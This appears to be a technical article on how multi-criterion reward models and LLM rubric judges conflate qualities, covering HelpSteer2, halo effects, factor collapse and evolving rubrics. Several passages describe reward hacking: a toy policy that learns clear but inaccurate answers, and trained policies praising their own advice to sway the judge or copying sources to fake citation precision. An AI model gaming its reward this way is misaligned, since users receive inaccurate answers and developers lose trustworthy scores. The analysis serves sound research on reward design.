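A reward can fail to measure a quality even when that quality has its own score, if the score mostly follows the raters' general opinion of the answer. Correctness may be an example in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of rated answers. It has the largest weight in the reward, but its ratings are almost interchangeable with those for helpfulness.

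### What the HelpSteer2 annotators rated

At least three annotators rated each answer on all five qualities. Wang and colleagues kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most and dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. That left 21,362 answers. The table shows how each quality correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer.

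| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Squaring the HelpSteer2 figure for correctness (0.943) shows that correctness ratings account for 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness ratings.

Wang and colleagues offer a harmless explanation for the correlation's rise from 0.85. Almost all the newer answers were coherent, so factual accuracy became the main difference between helpful and unhelpful answers. Part of the rise may also be statistical. Helpfulness ratings were more spread out in HelpSteer2 (a standard deviation of 1.27, up from 0.98), and a wider spread raises the correlation even when correctness ratings scatter around the trend as much as before. That alone would raise the correlation from 0.85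 to about 0.90.

The rating instructions also made helpfulness and correctness overlap. They described helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and counted completeness as part of correctness. To earn the top mark for correctness, an answer had to contain no false information, omit no necessary detail and finish the task. An accurate answer to half the question would therefore lose marks on both scales. Annotators also ticked separate boxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, but the reward model has no heads for these.

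The instructions did allow the correctness and helpfulness ratings to differ. In one worked example, the user asks for a yes or no answer. The reply "No" gets 4 for both, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

A rough calculation suggests that the annotators themselves added some of the correlation. Two annotators' correctness ratings agreed at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If that figure is treated as a correlation, the average ratings from two separate panels of three people would correlate at

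$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

The result for helpfulness is the same. So even if helpfulness and correctness were a single quality, ratings with unrelated errors would correlate at only about 0.92. The reported 0.943 is slightly higher, which suggests that an annotator's errors tend to affect both ratings. A halo effect would cause this, but so would an annotator mistakenly judging a claim false and lowering both ratings. But the gap is small, and the agreement statistic only approximates a correlation.

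Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the human ratings with automated verdicts and found the same correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in a sample of 90 answers. They then gave four automated judges a criterion, paraphrased from the HelpSteer2 instructions, that a correct answer includes all pertinent facts and contains no factual errors. The judges' agreement with the human correctness ratings was only 0.16 to 0.30, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity.

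Rao and Callison-Burch offer an exploratory explanation, suggesting that annotators were partly rating overall helpfulness when they scored correctness. Alternatively, the judges may check facts badly, or the paraphrase may have lost part of the original instructions. However, another judge, whose training data included HelpSteer2's ratings, reached 0.49 with the same criterion, which is consistent with annotators following a habit that the criterion's wording does not convey. Having independent fact-checkers rate the same answers would be a more direct test.

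### How a shared network adds correlation

A reward model can make the scores even more alike than the ratings. Each head multiplies the same vector of features $f$, from the network's final layer, by its own weights. Let $h$ be the helpfulness rating and $c$ the correctness rating, both measured from their averages. Write $c = ah + d$, where $a$ is a constant and $d$ is the part of the correctness rating that helpfulness does not predict. The weights that minimise the squared error are then

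$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[f c] = a\,w_h + \Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[f d], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

If the features carry no information about $d$, the last term is zero. The correctness score then equals $a$ times the helpfulness score, so the two heads correlate perfectly, even though the ratings correlate at 0.94. For example, a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer might belong to $d$, and a network with no information about the right dose has no feature for that error.

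The derivation treats the network as fixed. If the developer also trains the network, it can learn features for $d$, but these improve its predictions only slightly. In HelpSteer2, $d$ makes up 11 per cent of the variation in correctness ratings, and some of that is noise.

Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed when they fitted the 19 heads of their reward model, ArmoRM, to ratings from several datasets. The network came from an earlier reward model that had learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, so its features were already trained for a single overall judgement. Some heads overlap by design. ArmoRM has separate helpfulness heads for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and HelpSteer's correctness closely resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept these heads separate because the raters and instructions differed.

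They also found that most heads correlated strongly with verbosity, though they gave no figures. To keep the reward from favouring wordy answers, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's answers. The adjustment leaves in place anything else that the heads share. Suppose two heads correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.60 with verbosity. Removing verbosity (by ordinary rather than rank correlation) lowers their correlation only to

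$$\frac{0.90 - 0.60 \times 0.60}{1 - 0.60^2} \approx 0.84$$

A trained policy may also write answers unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation with verbosity could return.

### How little several similar scores can add

Principal component analysis shows how much separate information a set of scores contains. It replaces the scores with uncorrelated combinations of them, starting with the one that captures the most variation. Suppose there are $k$ scores, each scaled to a variance of 1, and every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$. The first component is then proportional to their average. It has a variance of $1 + (k-1)\rho$ out of a total of $k$, so its share is

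$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

| Correlation between each pair of five scores | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 84% |
| 0.93 | 94% |

At 0.93, the other four components share the remaining 6 per cent.

HelpSteer2 has not collapsed this far, because complexity and verbosity vary almost independently of helpfulness. But helpfulness and correctness carry 76 per cent of the total weight in the reward, and the first component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in those two ratings. Changing their relative weights therefore has little effect. Doubling the weight on correctness from 0.8 to 1.6 would give a weighted sum of the two ratings that still correlates with the old one at more than 0.998.

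Collapse also makes the scores less useful for detecting a decline in quality. Suppose training makes answers worse in a way that all five heads should detect, and each head misses the decline one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all five miss it with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000. If they share one signal, all five miss it one time in ten. Even if the heads share a signal on only one occasion in a hundred and are otherwise independent, they all miss the decline about once in 1,000.

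If only accuracy declines, only the accuracy head should react. Independent heads for helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity then add no protection, so protecting accuracy depends on the accuracy head measuring it correctly.

HelpSteer2's training results do not settle whether its correctness head protects accuracy. Wang and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy based on Llama 3 70B on the weighted reward. The policy's score on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.603 to 0.563 despite the large weight on correctness. They suspect the score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of this version of TruthfulQA. In another experiment, they used the same reward to choose the best and worst of ten answers as training examples, and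 the TruthfulQA score held steady at 0.63. The fall therefore seems to depend on the training method or the prompts as well as the reward.

### Benefits of related scores and a shared network

A high correlation alone does not show a fault, because good answers are often good in several ways. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses this pattern to estimate an answer's general quality from all its rubric verdicts. That estimate explained 73 to 85 per cent of the dependence between pairs of verdicts.

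Correlated scores can also affect decisions differently. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined five criteria across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The criteria probably measured only two or three factors, and the scores for data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74. Yet each criterion added information about whether to accept the work. Three did so mainly by blocking acceptance near a minimum score. Averaging over all attempts can hide the few cases in which one criterion matters a great deal.

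Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with both a preference head and attribute heads, and argue that sharing the network improves the reward model. Developers have many pairwise preferences but few good attribute ratings. The network learns from the preferences which answers are better overall, and learns from the ratings to distinguish different kinds of quality. The paper's Theorem 2 predicts that, given enough data and a network that suits both tasks, joint training lowers the prediction error of both kinds of head.

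They compared this design with attribute heads trained alone. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table gives results for the average of the attribute heads.

| Network and attribute ratings | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, alone | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
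| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

The preference head's score on RewardBench also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0, with Gemma 2B and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and scored their answers with a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. That score rose and then fell when the reward came from an ordinary preference model, but kept rising when it came from the jointly trained model.

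These results are good evidence that joint training improves the overall ranking of answers and makes some reward hacking harder. They do not show that the correctness head responds to errors, because the benchmark comparison averages the attribute heads and the larger reward model gives only one overall score. Lower prediction error means closer agreement with the ratings, so if the ratings contain a halo effect, a better head reproduces it more exactly. Policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as those trained on the average of all the heads. That fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the preference head learns the information in the ratings, but the same result would also occur if the heads mostly shared one signal.

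Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the average attribute score. In Theorem 1, $r_s$ is the preference score, $r_m$ is the average of the attribute scores, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that are zero or positive:

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the preferences and the attribute ratings are, on the whole, not negatively related. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average for the attribute scores. This guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, because the theorem also assumes bounded features. Bounded features keep both scores bounded, so a large enough $\varepsilon$ would satisfy the inequality for any reward model. Even with a small $\varepsilon$, a minimum average does not prevent a single attribute score from falling. If correctness falls by 2 points while four other scores rise by 0.5 each, the average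 stays the same.

### When training separates the scores

A correlation measured before training may not hold among the answers a policy produces during training. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness comes from answers to more than 10,000 prompts, written by several generations of models and by humans. GRPO compares the policy's own answers to a single prompt, which probably differ much less in overall quality. If the standard deviation of their helpfulness ratings were 0.4 instead of 1.27, and correctness still varied as much around its trend with helpfulness, the correlation would fall from 0.94 to about 0.67. Predicting the early effect of training on accuracy requires the covariance within each prompt, which a figure for the whole dataset doesn't give.

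Training then changes which answers the policy writes. Suppose that of every 100 answers from the base model, 45 are clear and accurate, 45 are neither, 5 are only clear and 5 are only accurate. The correlation between the two qualities is then 0.80. The accuracy head has learned to score clarity, so the reward depends on how an answer reads. Unclear answers get a reward of 0, and clear, accurate ones get 0.80. Clear but inaccurate answers get 0.85, because they leave out awkward qualifications. With these invented numbers, the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the following results.

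| Policy | Average reward | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 50% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.79 | 86% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.83 | 42% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.85 | 6% |

At first, the policy gains reward by writing more clearly, and accuracy rises with clarity. Once nearly every answer is clear, the policy can gain more reward only by writing answers that are clear but inaccurate. Clarity and accuracy were correlated in the base model's answers because good answers were both clear and accurate, but the correlation disappeared during training.

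A developer could not detect the change from the heads, because the scores for clarity and accuracy would keep rising together. The developer would have to check the facts in the trained policy's answers without relying on the heads.

### Weighting correlated criteria

Developers can at least stop the reward from counting the same thing several times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes this problem in rubrics that weight all criteria equally, where overlapping criteria credit one recommendation more than once and several minor style points can outweigh factual correctness.

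*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes weights that depend on the correlations between criteria. The method, called whitening, converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance and then gives those equal weight. If $\Sigma$ is now the correlation matrix of the scores, and each score has a variance of 1, the weights on the original scores are

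$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The calculation needs no human labels.

If two criteria correlate at 0.93 and a third is unrelated to them, each of the similar criteria gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.93}$, or 0.72, and the third gets 1. The pair's share of the variation in the reward falls from 79 to 67 per cent. This reduces the repeated credit, but the pair still contributes twice as much as the third criterion.

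Whitening does not help when factor collapse affects every score equally. If all five scores correlate at 0.93 with one another, each gets a weight of 0.46, and the reward ranks answers as it would with any other equal weights. Whitening also does not account for how much each criterion matters. Accuracy may correlate with several other criteria because good answers are usually accurate, and whitening would then reduce its weight relative to an unrelated formatting criterion. A developer who wants to protect accuracy has to set its weight by its importance as well as its overlap with other criteria.

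Changing the weights cannot make the reward measure a missing quality, because the reward still combines the same scores. In the burn example, the answers with and without butter receive the same verdicts on all four criteria, so they receive the same reward under any weights. A separate stage of the method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* could help. In this stage, a language model splits criteria that fit more than two of the sampled answers into narrower ones, until it finds few new, valid ones. If one of the new criteria rules out harmful home remedies, the reward can distinguish the two answers.

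## Judges that score several criteria almost identically

Language models that judge answers can give nearly the same score for different qualities. Developers often ask a judge for several scores in one reply, which may encourage a halo effect. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four judges that scored answers on five criteria. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which the researchers call factor collapse. But these correlations probably compare whole models, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge can tell the criteria apart in a single answer.

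### Correlations over models and over answers

The study used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Feuer and colleagues had the judge give a verdict on each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style), then consider how much each criterion mattered for that question, and then give an overall verdict. They told the judge not to mix criteria, but the definitions overlapped because a correct answer also had to follow any instructions about style and formatting.

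The researchers conclude that the scores have poor discriminant validity, meaning that scores for different qualities are similar even when the qualities differ. Suppose a teacher marks essays for spelling and argument. If a pupil who argues well but spells badly gets high marks for both, the spelling mark has poor discriminant validity. But if every pupil is either good at both or bad at both, the marks will agree even if the teacher judges each skill separately.

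The paper does not state whether it computed the correlations over models or over single answers. It probably used models, because the researchers say that the correlations, already high, rose further after they converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, which exist only for whole models. The 12 models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M gives answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations over these models.

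Averaging also raises the correlation. Suppose two criteria share nothing except the general quality of the model that wrote the answer, and this quality accounts for a share $v$ of the variation in each score. The two scores then correlate at $v$ over single answers. Over the averages of models that each answered $n$ questions, they correlate at

$$\frac{v}{v + (1-v)/n}$$

| Correlation over single answers | Correlation over model averages, $n = 500$ |
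|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.998 |

Scores can therefore correlate at 0.94 across models and still be almost unrelated on single answers. In GRPO training, the scores for single answers are the ones that matter.

Another of the paper's measures, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, may have a similar problem. It divides the average correlation between scores for different criteria by the average correlation between scores for the same criterion on different questions:

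$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\,\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a model's correctness on one question predicts its completeness on a second question about as well as it predicts its correctness on that question. Researchers usually treat values above 0.85 as a sign that the criteria overlap. But the formula ignores the sign of each correlation, so positive and negative chance correlations don't cancel out. With only 12 models, two unrelated sets of scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.24 by chance, which pushes the ratio towards 1 even when the criteria have nothing in common.

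Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring all the criteria in one reply did not cause their results. Real differences between the models would also keep the ranking stable, so the check does not show whether separate runs reduced the halo effect on individual answers.

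### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

The paper's other main result concerns single judgements. The researchers predicted each overall verdict from the five criterion scores, first with a weighted sum and then with a regression that also included the scores' squares and products. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the better of the two models left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
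|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Under a strong halo effect, one general impression would determine both the criterion scores and the verdict, so the scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores do not, so its verdicts cannot come mainly from an impression that also sets its scores. GPT-4o-mini's result fits a halo effect, but it also fits a judge that scores each criterion separately and then weighs the scores to reach a verdict.

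Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may be legitimate, because judges were instructed to weight the criteria differently for different questions, while the regression uses the same weights for every question. This explanation works only if the criterion scores differ, because changing the weights has no effect when the scores are identical.

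After the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to ratings, the weighted sum explained 99.8 per cent of the variation and the larger regression explained all of it. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty in the judgements, but averaging hundreds of verdicts into each rating would account for much of the change in fit. The larger regression's perfect fit is uninformative because it has 21 coefficients and at most 12 ratings to fit.

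### Criteria that follow the overall score

An earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), shows which criteria rise and fall together. It used the same benchmark and five criteria with a panel of four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the scores that each model received.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
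| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style follows the overall score so closely that every other criterion must correlate with style about as strongly as with the overall score. Style therefore correlates at about 0.96 with completeness, about 0.88 with correctness, and only about 0.11 with conciseness. So the judges did not reduce all five criteria to one signal, even at the level of whole models. Conciseness may be easier to separate because a judge can see how long an answer is but needs to know the subject to judge correctness.

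Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of the best-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13 per cent. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, lowered it by 96 per cent. Compressing them as much as possible lowered it by 63 per cent, although conciseness was one of the criteria.

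These changes show that tone influenced the verdict far more than a factual error did. The researchers report only the overall score, so it is unclear how the correctness score responded. If it fell sharply when a fact was wrong, the judge detected the error but gave it little weight, and a developer could fix that by setting the weights directly. Changing the weights would not help if the correctness score fell mainly when the tone was sarcastic.

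### Halo in essay scores

The strongest evidence against unusually severe halo in judges comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports an audit in which 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five skills. The audit was pre-registered, so its hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection began. It removes the part of each score that the essay's general quality predicts, then checks whether the remaining parts are correlated.

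In the invented example below, two judges score four essays for argument and grammar. The expected score is the same for both skills and comes from all the raters' scores combined.

| Essay | Expected score | Argument, both judges | Grammar, judge 1 | Grammar, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judge 1 seems to confuse argument with grammar, but judge 2 does not, although both judges' scores for the two skills are highly correlated (1.00 for judge 1 and 0.89 for judge 2). The difference appears in the residuals, which are the scores minus the expected scores. For argument, both judges' residuals are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Judge 1's grammar residuals are identical to these, so the correlation between its residuals is 1. Judge 2's grammar residuals are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the correlation is 0. Judge 2's scores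 correlated only because the better essays were better at both skills.

The audit calculates expected scores with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. In this model, the chance that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on skill $d$, in repetition $r$, satisfies

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's severity, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the skill, $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repetitions, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$.

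On the Brazilian essays, the judges' raw scores for different skills had average correlations between 0.48 and 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. The judges' residual correlations were much lower, from 0.15 to 0.49 with a mean of 0.26, so much of the raw correlation reflected the essays' general quality.

As planned, Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained human raters who had marked a different set of essays, in English. The comparison suggested that the judges showed slightly more halo than the human raters. But the essays and marking schemes differed, so Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays too, on the same traits as the human raters.

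| English essays | Judges' residual correlations | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo on either set than the human who was more prone to it. This check was not in the original plan, and Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

The check may also favour the judges, because each expected score came from 11 language models and only two humans. If the models tended to agree about an essay, their shared opinion would largely determine its estimated quality. A human who rated the whole essay higher than the models did would then have positive residuals on every trait, which would look like halo even if the human was right. When the statistical model was fitted to human scores alone, the humans' residual correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26, which is consistent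 with this explanation.

Another experiment in the audit avoids this comparison. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, this time with a separate request for each skill. The residual correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so real links between the skills cannot explain the drop. Asking for all the scores at once therefore seems to cause part of the halo effect. Developers can reduce it by asking for each score separately, though this takes more requests. The experiment does not show that the separate scores were more accurate.

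### Changing one property of a claim

A judge with little halo can still fail to detect the quality it is supposed to score. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to sentences and checked whether the judges changed their verdicts.

Some edits widened a claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more confident, for example by removing "may". A third group changed only the formatting, word order or formality, and should not have affected the verdict. Three people labelled the edits without knowing their purpose. A majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 edits meant to strengthen a claim, and the researchers used only those.

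A judge that changes its verdict at random will change it on many edits that matter, so sensitivity means little without a measure of stability. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90 per cent of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed their verdicts on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that strengthened a claim. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1 per cent. The judges detected wider claims more often (38.3 per cent) than more confident ones (26.2 per cent), and detected the removal of a hedge only 21.0 per cent of the time.

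A policy trained against such a judge could drop justified hedges with little loss of reward. The test is strict, since the edits are small and a judge may register a change without crossing the cut-off. The researchers had also planned to include padded sentences among the harmless edits, but left them out because the human labellers disagreed too often about whether the additions changed the claim. The test therefore doesn't show whether the judges are also stable on the long, padded answers that medical rubrics encouraged.

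The study used one criterion, so it cannot show whether editing one quality changes the scores for others. It does show that a score can fail to measure its intended quality even without factor collapse.

### A test that separates the explanations

Human experts' scores on different criteria also correlate, but they are not interchangeable. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, the benchmark of consulting tasks described earlier, the average correlation between criteria was about 0.60, and data integrity and execution precision were the most closely correlated pair. The experts still sometimes marked down one of these two while finding the other acceptable. Among the attempts that passed at least 80 per cent of the task's specific checks, 12 scored below 2 out of 3 on exactly one criterion, and in nine of these that criterion was data integrity or execution precision.

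The paper counts these 12 attempts as rejections caused by a single criterion. That is a slight overstatement, because its acceptance rule requires an average of 2.5 and allows an individual score of 1. Neither analytical rigour nor relevance was ever the only low score, so there is little evidence that all five criteria affected decisions independently.

Criterion scores can be highly correlated because the qualities occur together, the definitions overlap, or the judge has a halo effect. Developers can tell these causes apart with the test from the first section, changing one quality at a time and recording every criterion score before and after. In the burn example, they could start with a sound answer and make two versions, one that recommends butter and one that keeps the original advice but uses a sarcastic tone. The accuracy score could respond in several ways, shown here with invented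 numbers.

| What the accuracy score measures | Change after adding butter | Change after making the tone sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1.0 | 0 |
| A general impression affected by errors and tone | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A general impression affected mainly by tone | 0 | −1.0 |
| Neither accuracy nor tone | 0 | 0 |

Good advice usually comes in a suitable tone, so all four kinds of score could correlate strongly with a style score on ordinary answers. The edits separate advice from tone by changing one quality at a time. People who know the subject would need to confirm that each edit changed only the intended quality, as Chen and colleagues' labellers did. Harmless edits would show how much the scores vary when quality stays the same. Repeating the test with a separate request for each criterion would show how much of any halo effect comes from scoring the criteria together.

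These studies all examine judges used for evaluation, and a judge may behave differently on the answers that a policy learns to write. Developers who use a judge for training should therefore run the test on answers from several saved versions of the policy. In the chat-rubric run by Xia and colleagues, described earlier, the policy's conciseness score fell while its total reward rose, which could not have happened if the judge had scored every criterion identically. This is some evidence that scores can stay separate during training. But conciseness was also the criterion whose scores differed from the others in Arena-Hard Auto, so the run does not show whether a training judge can separate correctness from completeness or style.

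## Changing the criteria during training

Developers usually write a rubric before training, but some faults appear only in the answers the policy later learns to write. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe policies that learned to praise their own advice as highly relevant, which often persuaded the judge that it was. A rubric writer would have little reason to forbid such self-praise in advance.

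Several methods change the list of criteria, either during training or just before it. A change can add a criterion for a missing quality, reduce judge error, or make a flawed list harder to exploit without fixing its flaws. Any of these can raise a benchmark score, so a higher score alone does not show that the policy has stopped losing qualities the list omits.

### New criteria from pairs of answers

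Rezaei and colleagues extend a human-written rubric at every training step. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows.

1. The current policy and a comparison policy each write eight answers. The comparison policy is either the base model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads the answers in pairs, together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on one of the two answers.
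3. A further request merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The training judge grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but a model that compares them can write a criterion that rewards the useful addition or penalizes the unnecessary one.

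The paper also gives a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. If $g_U$ is the policy update under the true reward and $g_R$ is the update under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. Moving a criterion from the missing group into the rubric lowers this limit on the error. The argument assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct and that people really want what the new criterion rewards. A new criterion that rewards needless detail makes the list longer and the reward worse.

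Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts. The table gives its score on human-written criteria for new prompts, and how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without a rubric, chose its answer over the base model's in both orders of presentation. The last two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following, before and after correcting for answer length.

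| Criteria in the reward | Human-written criteria | Rubric-free wins | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (base model) | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
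| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The rubric-free wins are the best evidence that the new criteria added something the original list lacked. Gemini judged the answers without seeing either list, and the policy's win rate was 5 to 6 points higher when the reward included criteria from pairs. The AlpacaEval gains are less impressive, because most of them disappear after correcting for length. Comparing answers with those from the previous step raised the corrected score to 30.4, while adding the same general criteria to every prompt raised it to 30.3.

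Like the presence-based criteria in the medical rubrics, the new criteria can also encourage longer answers by rewarding added material. For a prompt about a chemical synthesis, o3-mini produced 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. One, with a weight of 3, rewards concise answers, while at least seven reward more content, such as purification, reaction monitoring, cost analysis and advice on larger-scale production.

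### Rubrics that evolve with a research model

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use changing rubrics to train a model that searches for sources and writes cited reports. For most training questions, they first search the web and give the results to GPT-4.1, which writes criteria that stay in the rubric throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the model's answers to a question, including the searches behind them, and proposes new criteria. These can be positive, rewarding strengths or new information that the rubric does not yet cover, or negative, penalising bad habits such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make citations look precise.

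To limit the cost of grading, the researchers delete any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, since it cannot affect how GRPO ranks them. They rank the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keep those at the top. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This rule favours criteria that divide the answers evenly, regardless of their importance. In a group of 16, a formatting criterion that half the answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50. A criterion against a dangerous dose that only one answer recommends has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the rule would delete it before the formatting criterion if space ran out. The rule also deletes any criterion that every answer fails. If all 16 answers to the burn question recommended butter, the rule would delete a new criterion against butter, and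 GPT-4.1 would have to propose that criterion again once some answers stopped recommending butter.

When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than when the criteria changed, and the gap widened as training continued. Changing the criteria therefore seems to help modestly. The benchmarks also grade with rubrics that people wrote or checked. The method can supply a missing quality, but the average score doesn't show which qualities it supplied here, or whether the gain came from new knowledge or from penalties for bad habits.

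### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in the criteria before the policy exploits them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors in a reward matter most among high-scoring answers, because training makes those answers more common. If an excellent answer and an adequate one both meet every criterion, the reward does not favor the excellent one. In the paper's method, a language model writes each rubric from example answers that did not come from the policy, so that the rubric can distinguish answers near the top of the scale.

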